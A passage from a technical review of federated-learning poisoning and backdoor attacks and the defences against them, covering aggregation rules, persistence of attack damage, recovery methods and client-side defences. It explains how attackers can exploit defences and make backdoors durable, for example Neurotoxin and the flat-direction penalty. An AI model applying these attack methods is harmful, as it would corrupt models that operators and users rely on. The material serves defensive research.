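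1. For each parameter, it finds the largest and the smallest value that any client sent. These values form two extreme vectors, $u_{\max}$ and $u_{\min}$.
2. It gives each client the score $s_i = \min(\lVert u_i - u_{\max} \rVert,\ \lVert u_i - u_{\min} \rVert)$, the distance to the nearer extreme.
3. It takes the update with the highest score and adds $m$ copies of it. In most tests, $m$ was half the number of clients.

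The copies are meant to make the updates more uniform, so that attackers have less variation to hide in. The results were very good with 100 clients, 20 of them malicious. The table gives percentage error rates under the 2019 attack on the trimmed mean, which was the most harmful attack for most of the older rules.

| Rule | Fashion-MNIST, no attack | Fashion-MNIST, attack | CIFAR-10, no attack | CIFAR-10, attack |
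|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | 18 | 38 | 22 | 83 |
| Trimmed mean | 21 | 47 | 25 | 79 |
| Median | 23 | 35 | 25 | 84 |
| FoundationFL with trimmed mean | 18 | 19 | 22 | 25 |
| FoundationFL with median | 18 | 18 | 23 | 24 |

FoundationFL also cut the success rate of a backdoor attack on CIFAR-10 from 96% to 2%. On handwritten digits, its error rate stayed at or below 12% with up to 45% malicious clients. When half the clients were malicious, one attack raised the error rate to 27% with the median and 64% with the trimmed mean. This fits the one-half limit, since copies of an update contain no new information.

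These results don't settle the argument about new rules, because FoundationFL is itself a new aggregation rule that uses an old one as its last step. Its choice of which update to copy also gives attackers a new target. Fang and colleagues assume that attackers cannot see the synthetic updates, but they also assume that attackers know the rule and every client's update, which is enough to work out which update the server will copy.

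Suppose six honest clients send 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and 1.3, and two attackers send −50 and −24. The plain median is 0.95. FoundationFL takes 1.3 and −50 as the extremes. The update −24 is at least 25.3 away from both, while every honest update is within 0.5 of 1.3. The server therefore adds four copies of −24, and the median of the resulting twelve values is −11.6.

If the server has $n$ clients and copies a malicious update $n/2$ times, attackers need only a quarter of the clients, instead of half, to control the median. The trimmed mean does worse than the median when the server cuts only as many values at each end as there are attackers, which was the default in the tests. If 98 honest clients send values around 1.0 and two attackers send −50 and −24, the server adds 50 copies of −24 and cuts only two values at each end. The trimmed mean is then about −7.6.

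The paper includes two attacks that it calls adaptive, but both come from Baruch and colleagues' 2019 paper and do not target the choice of the copied update. In another test, the server used the selected update alone, and the error on digits rose from 8% to 91% under two attacks, which suggests that the server had selected malicious updates. With the median or the trimmed mean as the last step, the error under the same attacks stayed between 5% and 7%. Testing an attack designed to make the server select a malicious update would show how much of that protection remains.

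The convergence proof does not fill this gap, because it assumes that the server generates the synthetic updates from a clean dataset with the same distribution as the clients' data. The actual method has no such dataset. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that they make this assumption only for the theory, but it means the proof does not cover the step that attackers could exploit.

Yue and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion about new rules. They found a weakness in every existing defence they studied, and found that defences presented as needing no knowledge of the attack often rely on hidden assumptions, for example that malicious updates are unusually long. Their server switches between several defences. They then designed an attack called Trapsetter, which leads the model to a nearby but poor solution, and report that it did 5–15% more damage than earlier attacks. Fang and colleagues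 are probably right that the median and the trimmed mean can work better than their basic versions suggest, but Yue and colleagues' caution fits the evidence better.

### Clusters and compression traces

EnCAgg requires the server to know at least two honest clients. The server projects all updates onto the two directions in which they vary most. It then groups them by joining points within a certain radius of one another, using the distance between two of the known honest clients to set the radius. It keeps the group that contains the known honest clients, or the group nearest to them, along with isolated updates that might be honest. A small generator then places artificial points around the edge of the honest group. When the server groups the points again, these artificial points can connect isolated honest updates to the group. Finally, the server averages the real updates in the group.

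Known honest clients let the server identify the right group even when the attackers form a larger one, which it could not do by counting updates. But the projection hides any differences between updates outside the two chosen directions. The paper's upper bound on the hidden squared distance grows with the number of clients times the number of parameters. For 100 clients and the digit-recognition network, it is about 330 million times the variance along the second direction. This bound is very pessimistic, but it does not rule out large hidden changes by an attacker who plans for the projection.

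Shome and Eiers look for signs of an attack in how updates respond to compression. Clients often compress their updates to save bandwidth, which loses some precision. In their method, CRAFT, the server decompresses each update, compresses it again and records five numbers, including the distortion, the share of values that end up near zero and the compressed size. It then finds the smallest region in this five-dimensional space that is centred on one client and contains more than half of the clients. A client at distance $d$ from the centre, measured in radii of that region, gets the weight $1/(1 + (2d)^4)$. This weight is only about 6% at the edge of the region, so even some honest clients in the majority have little influence. Finally, the server takes a weighted median.

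CRAFT had the best accuracy in seven of 18 combinations of dataset and attack, and was within 1.7 percentage points of the best in the others. DnC, the 2021 rule that looks for unusual directions, was best in eight, but the server has to supply the expected number of attackers. CRAFT's main advantage is therefore that it doesn't need this number. On CIFAR-10, it took 1.35 seconds per round, compared with 0.40 for averaging. The compression numbers come entirely from the updates, so CRAFT still needs an honest majority. It also needs honest clients to behave alike, and under the Min-Max attack the gap between honest and malicious clients shrank as the clients' data became less similar.

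The table shows what each of these defences adds and how hard its authors tested it.

| Defence | Information beyond the updates | Malicious share in tests | Attack designed against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss-based clustering (2025) | 4,000–5,000 trusted examples | 50% | none |
| FoundationFL (2025) | none | 20%, varied up to 50% | none aimed at the copied update |
| FoggyTrust (2026) | 100 trusted examples per group | 20% | none |
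| EnCAgg (2026) | at least two known honest clients | low and high, changing between rounds | none; attackers do not know the rule |
| CRAFT (2026) | none | 36% in the main tests | one, which varied only the update's size |

The adaptive attackers in CRAFT reversed the honest update and searched for the length that would do the most harm after the server weighted the updates. On CIFAR-10, this did little more damage than the standard attack. On Fashion-MNIST, the damage was larger, and the attackers' weight rose sharply in some rounds, though never to their 36% share of the clients. This is only a first test, because the attackers could not change the direction of their updates to imitate the compression traces of honest clients.

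### Many models and a vote

All these defences could fail against a new attack. *Provably Secure Federated Learning against Malicious Clients* (Cao, Jia and Gong, 2021) avoids this by limiting how many models each malicious client can affect. The server trains many global models, each with a small random subset of the clients, and the models vote on every prediction. For a given input, the server can then calculate a certificate, which is a number of malicious clients that provably cannot change the outcome of the vote.

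The calculation is simplest if the groups do not overlap. Suppose the server divides 1,000 clients into 100 groups of ten and trains one model per group. One malicious client may ruin its own group's model but cannot affect the other 99. If 80 models vote for "cat" and ten for "dog", each attacker can at worst turn one "cat" vote into a "dog" vote. With 34 attackers, "cat" still wins by 46 to 44, and with 35 the vote is tied. The prediction for this input is therefore certified against up to 34 malicious clients, or 3.4% of the total. The highest possible certificate, which requires a unanimous vote, is 49 clients.

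Random subsets work similarly. If 20 of 1,000 clients are malicious and each model uses ten clients, about 82% of the models have no malicious client. The attackers control at most 18% of the votes, so they cannot overturn a lead of more than 37 percentage points. A unanimous vote would withstand about 66 attackers. Cao, Jia and Gong report a certified accuracy of 88% on handwritten digits with 20 malicious clients among 1,000, which means that for 88% of the test images the vote was correct and the attackers could not have changed it.

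The certificate covers both backdoors and untargeted attacks, and it holds for non-IID data and any aggregation rule, even the plain mean. But the server has to train many models, each on the data of only a few clients. Smaller groups allow larger certificates but produce weaker models, and if the clients' data differ, a group of ten may have no examples of some classes. Each certificate also holds only up to a certain number of malicious clients, and an attacker with 100 fake clients would exceed that number in all of these examples.

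## Why can the damage remain after the attack has stopped?

The defences described so far try to keep malicious updates out of the global model or to outvote the models that contain them. If a malicious update gets through, every later round starts from a damaged model, and honest clients' training on clean data may not repair it quickly. In Sun and colleagues' half-malicious rounds, a single wrongly labelled image was enough to cause damage that lasted more than ten rounds under the median and the trimmed mean.

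### The attack effect on parameters

Sun and colleagues compare the actual global model $w_t$ with the model $w_t^{\text{clean}}$ that the server would hold if the malicious clients had always trained honestly. They call the difference the attack effect on parameters (AEP):

$$\delta_t = w_t^{\text{clean}} - w_t$$

Suppose the attackers take part in one round and then stay away. To isolate the effect of that round, let the same honest clients train on the same batches in both versions from then on, so that only the starting points differ. In one step with learning rate $\eta$, client $k$ moves from $w$ in the actual version and from $w + \delta$ in the clean one. If $L_k$ is the client's loss, the difference after the step is

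$$\delta' = \delta - \eta\bigl(\nabla L_k(w + \delta) - \nabla L_k(w)\bigr) \approx \bigl(I - \eta\, \nabla^2 L_k(w)\bigr)\,\delta$$

$I$ is the identity matrix, and $\nabla^2 L_k$ is the Hessian, the matrix of the loss's second derivatives, which describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction and so how much the gradient changes when the model moves that way. The approximation treats the curvature as constant between the two models. It is exact for a quadratic loss and accurate for a small AEP, but it may be inaccurate after a large jump such as model replacement.

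Each further step multiplies the AEP by another factor of this kind, and the server then averages the clients' results. For a round with $K$ local steps per client, this gives Sun and colleagues' recursion:

$$\delta_t \approx \Bigl[\,\sum_{k \in S_t} a_k \prod_{i=1}^{K} \bigl(I - \eta\, \nabla^2 L_{k,i}\bigr)\Bigr]\, \delta_{t-1}$$

where $\nabla^2 L_{k,i}$ is the Hessian for the batch that client $k$ uses in step $i$.

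### Curved and flat directions

Suppose a model has two parameters, and every honest client's loss is $\tfrac12 (w_1 - 1)^2$. The curvature is 1 along the first parameter and 0 along the second, which does not affect the loss. An attack shifts both parameters by 1. With a learning rate of 0.1, each honest step multiplies the first component of the AEP by $1 - 0.1 \times 1 = 0.9$ and the second by $1 - 0.1 \times 0 = 1$. After twenty steps, the first component has shrunk to $0.9^{20}$, about 12% of its original size, and the second has not changed.

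Damage can last even in a direction that is not perfectly flat. With a curvature of 0.01, 98% of the AEP remains after twenty steps. If the curvature is negative, as it can be in a neural network, the AEP grows. A lower learning rate also slows recovery. With a learning rate of 0.01 instead of 0.1, 82% of the first component remains after twenty steps, so an attack late in training takes longer to undo if the operator has lowered the learning rate by then.

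A shift in a flat direction does not change the honest clients' loss, but it can change the model's answers for inputs that those clients don't have, such as the cars with racing stripes. No honest gradient will then move it back. Lasting damage is therefore mainly a problem with targeted attacks. An untargeted attack has to raise the honest clients' loss, and honest training usually pushes back in the directions that do so. (It may still leave the model near a different, poorer solution, which the recursion cannot describe.)

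### Evidence from one training run

Sun and colleagues tested this explanation on Fashion-MNIST by having the malicious clients train twice in each adversarial round, once honestly and once with the attack. They took the difference between the two resulting global models as that round's AEP and multiplied it by the honest clients' Hessians in the next round. A result near zero means the damage barely changes the honest clients' gradients.

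In round 5, the first adversarial round, the measure was 3.56, and the effect of the attack faded quickly. In the nine later adversarial rounds, the measure was between 0.00 and 0.07, and the effect lasted until the next attack.

This fits the explanation, but the evidence is one run with only one large value. That value came very early in training, when much else about the model differs too. The measure also depends on the size of the AEP, so a small AEP gives a low value whatever its direction.

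A second test is more convincing. The attackers added a penalty to their training that steered the AEP towards flat directions. This lowered the measure from 3.56 to 1.06 in round 5, from 0.05 to 0.00 in round 60, and from 0.07 to 0.00 in round 67. The attacks in all three rounds then lasted longer. Attackers can therefore use this penalty to make their damage more durable.

### Why non-IID data and a single image make it worse

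A client that holds only a few classes trains only some of the parameters. Sun and colleagues argue that its Hessian therefore contains more zeros and is likely to have more flat directions. More zeros do not guarantee more flat directions, since the identity matrix is mostly zeros and has none. But if a client's loss does not depend on a parameter at all, that parameter's whole row and column are zero, and its direction is flat for that client.

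The recursion also shows that uneven data slow the repair when clients take many local steps. Suppose the curvature in some direction averages 0.1 over ten clients, the learning rate is 0.1, and each client takes twenty steps per round. If the data are IID, every client has a curvature of 0.1, and 82% of the AEP remains after a round. If one client holds all the relevant data, its curvature is 1, and 12% of the AEP remains in its model after its local steps. All of the AEP remains in the other nine models, so 91% remains after averaging. Halving the AEP then takes eight rounds instead of four. With one local step per round, 99% would remain in both cases.

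Each target image limits the attackers' choice of AEP because, to a first approximation, it adds one equation that the AEP must satisfy. If honest training leaves five flat directions, an AEP within them can usually satisfy one equation, but usually not ten. With ten target images, part of the AEP therefore usually has to lie in curved directions, where honest training shrinks it. Real networks may have many more flat directions, but having fewer target images still leaves the attackers more AEPs to choose from.

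Sun and colleagues' results agree with this, although they defined recovery differently, as the point where the model's confidence in the wrong label for a single image fell below 50%.

### How long backdoors last

Ordinary backdoors often fade soon after the attackers leave. *Neurotoxin* (Zhang, Panda and colleagues, 2022) makes them last longer without calculating a Hessian. The attacker finds the small share of parameters that changed most in the global model's latest update and trains the backdoor using only the others. A few parameters usually account for most of an honest gradient's norm, so later honest updates are less likely to overwrite the backdoor. Small gradients are much easier to observe than low curvature, though the two are not the same.

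*Neurotoxin: Durable Backdoors in Federated Learning* defines a backdoor's lifespan as the number of rounds after the attack in which its accuracy stays above 50%. The main tests trained a next-word predictor on Reddit posts, using norm clipping and 8,000 clients, ten of which took part in each round. In one test, an ordinary backdoor's accuracy fell below 50% after 11 rounds and to zero after 24. With the paper's Neurotoxin attack, accuracy stayed above 50% for 67 rounds and above zero for more than 170.

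The gain was largest for triggers that appear often in honest clients' data. Neurotoxin raised the lifespan from 32 rounds to 122 for a trigger of one common word, and from 78 to 123 for a three-word phrase. An ordinary attack on a common word changes parameters that honest clients also use, so their training soon overwrites the changes.

Zhang, Panda and colleagues also measured the curvature of the attackers' loss. Its Hessian determines how well the backdoor withstands the changes that honest training makes anyway, while the honest clients' Hessians determine whether training counteracts the damage. On CIFAR-10, Neurotoxin reached a flatter point of the attackers' loss than the ordinary attack did, and its backdoor lasted longer.

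Newer attacks last longer still. *Infighting in the Dark* (2024) ran an attack for 100 rounds and then trained for another 900 without it. At the end, its own backdoor and an earlier one called A3FL still worked more than 90% of the time, while the other attacks it tested faded rapidly. *SPA* (2025) reports over 90% success for more than 900 rounds after the attack. Neither test included a defence. *Enhancing the Effectiveness and Durability of Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) tested against a defence called FLAME. Its backdoor stayed effective after the attackers left in round 400, while Neurotoxin's gradually declined.

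Robust rules do not reliably prevent such long-lived backdoors. In *DOPA* (2025), a backdoor from a single malicious client kept a success rate near 100% through 2,000 rounds under an approximate geometric median and remained effective for up to 1,200 rounds under the trimmed mean.

If the flat-direction explanation is right, backdoors for unusual inputs should last longest, but the evidence is mixed. *Mingling with the Good to Backdoor Federated Learning* (2025) reports that backdoors on rare or foreign images did better on CIFAR-10 than backdoors on ordinary ones, and attributes this to fewer conflicts with honest updates. On CIFAR-100, however, backdoors on foreign images did worse than those on ordinary ones.

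Lifespans from different papers are hard to compare because the models, attack lengths and defences differ. A backdoor's measured lifespan also depends on the success-rate threshold used. *STAIN-FL* (2026) found that a backdoor can settle at a lower success rate and stay active, so a short lifespan at a 50% threshold does not mean that the backdoor is gone.

### Is the server powerless?

Sun and colleagues conclude that no server-side defence can efficiently remove damage already in the global model, because the clients' Hessians determine whether the damage persists and the server cannot access them.

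If the AEP lies in a direction that is flat for all honest clients, their gradients are the same at the damaged model as at the clean one, so they send the same updates they would have sent without the attack. Any aggregation rule that uses only these updates, however robust, returns the same result in both cases, and the damage carries over in full. A better rule can therefore help during the adversarial round, but not afterwards.

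This claim is too strong if it covers every server-side defence, because the server can change the global model without knowing any Hessian, for example by adding random noise. In one of Zhang, Panda and colleagues' tests, noise too weak to reduce the model's accuracy cut the lifespan of Neurotoxin's backdoor from 70 rounds to 41, and the ordinary backdoor's from 17 to 13. Honest training corrects neither the backdoor nor the noise in flat directions, so the noise can build up there and disturb the backdoor. But 41 rounds is still a long time, and stronger noise reduces accuracy.

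The server can also get some information about the Hessians from the gradients that clients send. If a client sends a gradient of −3 when the model is at 0 and −2.5 when it is at 0.5, the server can work out that the curvature is 1. *FedRecover* (Cao, Jia and colleagues, 2022) uses this idea to estimate the product of each client's Hessian with a given vector from stored models and updates. The estimate is informative only about directions in which the stored models differ, and the server must be able to read individual updates, which secure aggregation prevents.

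### Returning to an earlier model or retraining

The server can discard the damaged model instead of waiting for the AEP to shrink. The simplest replacement is a copy saved before the attack, but Cao and colleagues point out that the start of the attack is unknown to the server. In the Fashion-MNIST run above, the first attack came in round 5, so only the models from the first four rounds were clean.

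The server can also exclude the malicious clients and retrain from the beginning, if it has identified them. This removes their influence but makes the remaining clients repeat all their work. FedRecover reduces that work by estimating most of their updates. Let $\bar w_t$ be the global model in round $t$ of the original training, $\bar g_t^k$ the gradient that client $k$ sent then, and $\hat w_t$ the model in the same round of the recovery. The server estimates the client's new gradient as

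$$\hat g_t^k = \bar g_t^k + \tilde H_t^k\,(\hat w_t - \bar w_t)$$

where $\tilde H_t^k$ is its approximation of the client's Hessian. For example, suppose a client's gradient is $w - 3$. If the original model was at 2, the client sent −1. If the recovered model is at 1, the estimate is $-1 + 1 \times (1 - 2) = -2$, which is exactly what the client would send.

Estimation errors can accumulate, so the clients calculate real updates in the first 20 rounds, every tenth round after that, and the last five. The server also requests a real update when an estimate looks abnormally large. In 2,000 rounds of training on handwritten digits, this schedule requires client work in about 220 rounds.

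In a test using the trimmed mean, where 40 of 100 clients were malicious, a backdoor reached a 100% success rate. FedRecover and full retraining both reduced this to 1%, with a 7% error rate on ordinary digits, but FedRecover required 88% less work from the clients than retraining did. Reusing the old updates without correcting them produced a model little better than random guessing.

FedRecover needed up to 200 GB of server storage in the experiments, and Cao and colleagues estimate that it would need about 100 TB for a million clients that each take part in 100 rounds with a small image network. The stored updates also put privacy at risk if someone breaks into the server after training.

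The proof that FedRecover approaches the retrained model assumes a strongly convex loss. Such a loss has no flat directions, so ordinary honest training would eventually remove the AEP even without FedRecover. The experiments are therefore better evidence than the theorem for the cases where recovery matters most.

*Towards Efficient and Certified Recovery from Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning* (Jiang, Shen and colleagues, 2024) presents Crab, a method that reduces the storage needed for recovery. Crab keeps updates from 60% of the rounds and 70% of the clients in each, or 42% of the total. It restarts from the latest stored model on which the malicious clients had only a limited influence. In tests with 40 rounds, this model came from rounds 5 to 7 when few clients were malicious, and from round 2 or 3 when half were. The limit applies to the size of the attackers' influence, not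 its direction, so a small change in a flat direction could remain.

Jiang and colleagues also found that FedRecover was unstable and took longer per round than retraining, at 15.1 seconds against 12.1 on CIFAR-10. This is consistent with the 88% saving, because FedRecover moves work from the clients to the server.

A server with clean data can fine-tune the damaged model instead, as in the safety tuning of language models. Cao and colleagues needed about 1,000 clean examples to match FedRecover on handwritten digits, and the fine-tuned model was much less accurate when those examples had a different mix of classes from the clients' data. *Adversarial Update-Based Federated Unlearning for Poisoned Model Recovery* (2026) builds a correction from stored updates and a small clean dataset. The server subtracts this correction from the model, and the remaining clients then fine-tune the model.

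Recovery also depends on how well the server has identified the attackers. FedRecover stayed about as accurate as retraining even when the server missed some attackers, except when it used plain averaging and missed 40% or more of them. However, the missed attackers mostly continued their original attack. *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses to Federated Unlearning* (2025) designed updates to keep the model poisoned during recovery and found that they defeated existing recovery methods. The paper proposes that the server check its estimates of the clients' updates before using them.

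## How can honest clients undo the damage in their own training?

A server needs stored updates, clean data or a list of the attackers to repair a damaged model. Honest clients need none of these, because they already retrain the model in every round and can change that training so the damage fades sooner. Their own data also gives them access to the curvature of their losses, which determines how long the attack effect on parameters (AEP) lasts.

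Such client-side defences also work under secure aggregation, because nobody has to read individual updates. An operator can therefore use them even when secure aggregation rules out a median or Krum.

### FL-WBC adds noise where the loss looks flat

FL-WBC, the defence that Sun and colleagues built on their analysis of the AEP, changes only a few lines of an honest client's training. For every batch after the first, the client does the following:

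1. It takes an ordinary gradient step with learning rate $\eta$.
2. For each parameter $j$, it compares the change in this step, $\Delta_j$, with the change in the step before, $\Delta_j^{\text{prev}}$.
3. It draws a random number $\Upsilon_j$ from a Laplace distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation $s$. Most such numbers are close to zero and a few are large.
4. It adds $\eta \Upsilon_j$ to the parameter if

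$$\lvert \Delta_j - \Delta_j^{\text{prev}} \rvert \le \eta\, \lvert \Upsilon_j \rvert$$

Each change is the gradient times $-\eta$, so two nearly equal changes mean that the gradient stayed nearly the same while the model moved, as it does in a flat direction. The client gets this information from steps it takes anyway, without calculating a Hessian.

The test is rough, because the change in a gradient depends on the distance moved as well as the curvature. In the earlier example with two parameters, the loss has a curvature of 1 along the first and 0 along the second. If the first parameter starts at 0 and the learning rate is 0.1, one step changes its gradient from −1 to −0.9. With $s = 0.4$, the client then adds noise to that parameter with a probability of $e^{-\sqrt2 \times 0.1/0.4}$, or 70%. The second parameter always gets noise, because its gradient stays the same. The two end up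 different mostly because honest training then corrects the noise in the first parameter but lets it build up in the second.

In Sun and colleagues' defence, the client adds noise to the parameters to disturb the flat directions of the Hessian. In this example, however, the second direction stays flat however far the parameter moves. If a clean and a damaged copy of the model received the same noise, their difference would not change. The defence can therefore remove the AEP only if the loss changes shape as the model moves. In a neural network it often does, because a shifted parameter can switch parts of the network on or off, and honest clients' gradients may then start to correct damage they previously left unchanged. The noise may also drown out the attackers' change. The experiments record only how quickly the wrong label fades, so they do not show which of these happens.

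### Results with plain averaging

Sun and colleagues tested FL-WBC without a robust rule in the setting described earlier, where five of the ten clients were malicious in about one round in ten. They compared it with differential privacy, which limits how much any one person's data can influence a model by shortening long gradients and adding noise to all parameters, either on the clients or on the server. This also weakens attacks. The table shows how many rounds each defence needed to remove the attack's effect and how much it reduced accuracy on ordinary images.

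| Wrongly labelled images | Data | FL-WBC | Differential privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | IID | 1 round, under 5% lost | over 5 rounds if under 5% lost |
| One | Non-IID | up to 5 rounds, under 5% lost | over 10 rounds if under 5% lost |
| One | Non-IID | up to 2 rounds, under 15% lost | over 3 rounds if under 30% lost |
| Ten | IID | 1 round, under 3% lost | 1 round, over 9% lost |
| Ten | Non-IID | 1 round, under 10% lost | 1 round, about 40% lost |

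FL-WBC did better in every comparison. Sun and colleagues say this is because it leaves most of the important parameters alone, and the results fit that explanation. With one image, the median and the trimmed mean needed more than ten rounds, so on these tests changing the clients' training helped more than using a better aggregation rule.

The phrase "nearly no accuracy drop" in the paper's abstract understates the loss. For a model with 90% accuracy, losing five percentage points raises the number of errors by half. An operator with non-IID data has to choose between a slow recovery and a larger drop in accuracy.

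The 50% recovery threshold is also lenient for a single image, because with ten classes a label with 45% confidence can still be the model's answer.

### What the theorems about FL-WBC prove

Sun and colleagues offer a robustness theorem for FL-WBC. Suppose the last attack was in round $\tau$, and each round has $n$ clients that take $K$ steps. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \delta_T - \delta_\tau \rVert^2 \;\ge\; \frac{P K s}{n} \sum_{t=\tau+1}^{T} \eta_t^2\, \Lambda_t$$

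where $\delta_t$ is the estimated AEP in round $t$, $\Lambda_t$ is a lower limit on its squared length, and $P$ appears to be the number of parameters. The theorem says that the AEP moves at least a certain distance from where the attack left it. An AEP that doubles in length satisfies this as well as one that disappears.

The assumptions make matters worse. The proof supposes that the steps by which the AEP changes average out to zero. But then

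$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \delta_T \rVert^2 = \lVert \delta_\tau \rVert^2 + \mathbb{E}\,\lVert \delta_T - \delta_\tau \rVert^2$$

so the expected squared length of the AEP increases by exactly the amount that the theorem guarantees. Taken literally, the theorem describes an AEP that wanders off and gets longer. To shrink, it would need steps that consistently point back towards zero, and the proof rules these out.

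The theorem also assumes that the noise leaves the Hessian with almost no flat directions, which is what the defence is supposed to achieve. Specifically, the Hessian must lengthen any vector, on average, by a factor of at least $\sqrt{Ps}$. For a network with $P = 1{,}663{,}370$ parameters and the noise strength used in the experiments, that factor is over 500, whether $s$ is the standard deviation or, as in the appendix, the variance. With a learning rate of 0.01, gradient descent already diverges when the curvature exceeds 200.

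A second theorem states that training with FL-WBC still converges to the best model. Like the proof for FedRecover, it assumes strongly convex losses, so it does not cover the flat directions that FL-WBC is meant for. The proof also uses $s^2$ as the expected squared length of the whole noise vector, but that is the value for a single parameter. With $d$ parameters, it can be as large as $d s^2$. The theorem still holds after this correction, but its error bound becomes much larger for a big model.

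None of this contradicts the experiments, but it leaves them as the only evidence for FL-WBC. They cover two small image datasets and one kind of attack.

### Could attackers adapt to the noise?

Sun and colleagues argue that "no effective attack can be adapted" to the defense, because attackers do not have the honest clients' data and cannot predict the noise or which clients the server will select next. They do not test an adapted attack.

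The argument that attackers cannot predict the noise is weak, because they do not need to know its exact values. They know how it is distributed, so they can add similar noise during their own training and keep a backdoor that survives it on average. The backdoor only has to withstand typical noise, so unpredictability does not stop it the way it protects a password, where one wrong character makes a guess fail.

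Attackers can also overcome the noise by making a larger change. A client with 600 images in batches of 32 takes 19 steps per round. With $s = 0.4$ and a learning rate of 0.01, the noise it adds to a flat parameter has a standard deviation of about 0.017 by the end of the round, and averaging over ten clients reduces this to 0.005. That would hardly affect an AEP of 1 in that parameter. In the experiments, the malicious clients trained normally, with the same learning rate as everyone else, so their changes were probably small enough for the noise to matter. Under plain averaging, however, they could send an update a hundred times as long. FL-WBC therefore needs at least a limit on the length of updates, which only the server can enforce.

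### LeadFL and attackers who come in bursts

Malicious clients do the most harm to a robust rule when they join in the same rounds. Suppose training runs for 100 rounds with ten clients each, and attackers can fill 100 of the 1,000 places. If they spread out evenly, they are one client in ten, and a median limits their influence in every round. If they instead concentrate the same 100 places in 20 rounds, they are half the clients in each of those rounds. *LeadFL* (Zhu, Roos and Chen, 2023) found that bursts like this, where the number of malicious clients varies widely from round to round, can get past existing defences on the server.

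Honest clients can also repair the model in the quiet rounds between bursts, but how much this helps depends on how quickly they do it. If one round in ten is adversarial, as in Sun and colleagues' tests, and the clients need one round to remove the effect, the global model is compromised after 10% of rounds. If they need five rounds, it is compromised after 41% of rounds, and if they need ten, after 65%. A client-side defence cannot help if the burst comes in the last round of training. An operator should therefore not deploy a model straight after a round of unknown clients, even if every honest client runs the defence.

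LeadFL adds a penalty on the Hessian to the honest clients' loss, so the clients shape the curvature deliberately instead of relying on noise to change it. Zhu and colleagues describe the aim as a Hessian that is "nullified". By Sun and colleagues' recursion, however, a Hessian of zero would leave an AEP already in the model unchanged. The idea makes sense as a way of removing the AEP if the whole factor $I - \eta H$, by which each honest step multiplies the AEP, goes to zero. With a learning rate of 0.01, this requires a curvature of 100 in every direction, though a curvature of 50 would still halve the AEP in each step.

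Such a penalty has to approximate the Hessian, because the full matrix for the digit-recognition network has nearly three trillion entries. Strong curvature also has a drawback, because it makes the loss rise faster when the next malicious update moves the model.

Zhu and colleagues prove that LeadFL converges and give its robustness guarantee as a certified radius. A certified radius is a proven limit, either on how far an attack can move the model or on how large an attack can be without changing any prediction. The first kind of limit is useful only if it is smaller than the shift a backdoor needs, which may be very small, as the earlier guarantees showed.

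Zhu and colleagues tested LeadFL alongside a server-side defence, and it often reduced backdoor success from above 75% to below 10%. They report that it always reduced accuracy less than the other client-side defences they tested. Because they paired LeadFL with a server-side defence, their results do not measure how well it would protect a server that only averages updates.

### FedDefender rehearses with wrong labels

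FL-WBC and LeadFL try to remove damage from the parameters. *FedDefender* (Park, Han and colleagues, 2023) instead trains local models that still work when someone disturbs them. The method is designed to counter untargeted attacks, and the paper compares it to a vaccination.

For each batch, the client makes a second version with some wrong labels. It does not choose them at random. It looks at how the model represents each image internally, finds the images most similar to it, and borrows the label of one of them. A cat is then more likely to become a dog than a lorry, so the disturbance stays realistic and does not wreck the model. The client takes one practice step on the wrong labels, calculates the gradient for the right labels at the disturbed model, and applies that gradient to the original model:

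$$\tilde w = w - \alpha\, \nabla L_{\text{wrong}}(w), \qquad w \leftarrow w - \eta\, \nabla L_{\text{right}}(\tilde w)$$

For example, suppose the right labels pull a single parameter $w$ towards 1 and the wrong ones pull it towards −1, with losses $\tfrac12(w-1)^2$ and $\tfrac12(w+1)^2$. From $w = 1$, a practice step on the wrong labels with $\alpha = 0.1$ moves the parameter to 0.8. The gradient for the right labels at 0.8 is −0.2, so the client increases the original $w$ a little. It repeats this until $w$ reaches about 1.22, where a practice step moves the parameter to 1. The model now reaches its best value after a bad step, but is slightly wrong if no bad step comes. A network with many parameters has more freedom, so training may find a setting that does well in both cases.

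FedDefender's other component changes how a client learns from the global model. In knowledge distillation, one model trains to match another's predictions. While training on its own narrow data, a client can use this to keep what the global model has learned from other clients. But if the global model is damaged, the client copies the damage too. Earlier work found that a network's last layer overfits to noisy updates more than its middle layers do, so Park and colleagues attach a small extra classifier to a middle layer and let only this classifier learn directly from the global model. The extra classifier and the main one then learn from each other, so the global model's knowledge reaches the last layer indirectly.

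This protects the client from further damage during local training, but the client still starts every round with the global model's parameters, including any AEP. The practice step, a single gradient step on swapped labels, imitates data poisoning fairly well but has little in common with an update that shifts every parameter by a third of a standard deviation in the most harmful direction. Park and colleagues report that FedDefender also helps against such attacks, but their headline accuracy gains of 17–20% were measured under poisoned labels and came from combining it with defences on the server.

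### Searching for the trigger, or resetting the layer

A client that suspects a backdoor can look for it with trigger inversion, which starts from ordinary images of one class and searches for the smallest pattern that makes the model assign them to another. A few pixels may be enough in a backdoored model, whereas a clean model usually needs a much larger change. In FLIP, another defence from 2023, honest clients stamp the patterns they find onto their own images and train on these with the correct labels. This is meant to lower the model's confidence on images with the real trigger, so that an operator can reject its answers for those images.

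Training on stamped images gives honest clients the data they lacked, so their gradients push against the backdoor directly.

The stamped images help only if the recovered pattern resembles the real trigger, and FLIP's theoretical analysis gives a condition on how good the recovery must be. The search suits small patches of pixels but would have trouble with a natural feature such as a racing stripe on a car. It would find nothing in Sun and colleagues' tests because the attack there uses no trigger.

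Li, Shen and colleagues (2026) present a more drastic method, Fed-CBE, in which clients periodically reset layers of the model in alternation. They designed it for attackers who build up a backdoor over many rounds, using updates too small for the server to reject. If a client resets a layer to values that do not depend on the damaged model, the AEP in that layer disappears from the client's copy, however flat the loss is there. Li, Shen and colleagues write that removing backdoors often reduces accuracy significantly because the backdoor and the main task share parameters. Resetting a layer removes both, so the client has to learn the layer again, and the result depends on how quickly honest training can restore the useful part.

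### HMSDFL makes the model less sensitive

Subtle attacks succeed because a small shift in the parameters can change a model's answers. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Model Stability Defense Against Model Poisoning in Federated Learning*, try to weaken this link. If $z$ stands for the model's outputs before it converts them to probabilities, a small shift $\varepsilon$ in the parameters $w$ changes them by about

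$$z(w + \varepsilon) - z(w) \approx J(w)\,\varepsilon$$

where the Jacobian $J$ lists how strongly each output reacts to each parameter. In their method, HMSDFL, every honest client minimises its usual loss plus a penalty, $L(w) + \lambda \lVert J(w) \rVert^2$, where the squared norm is the sum of the squares of all entries and $\lambda$ sets the strength.

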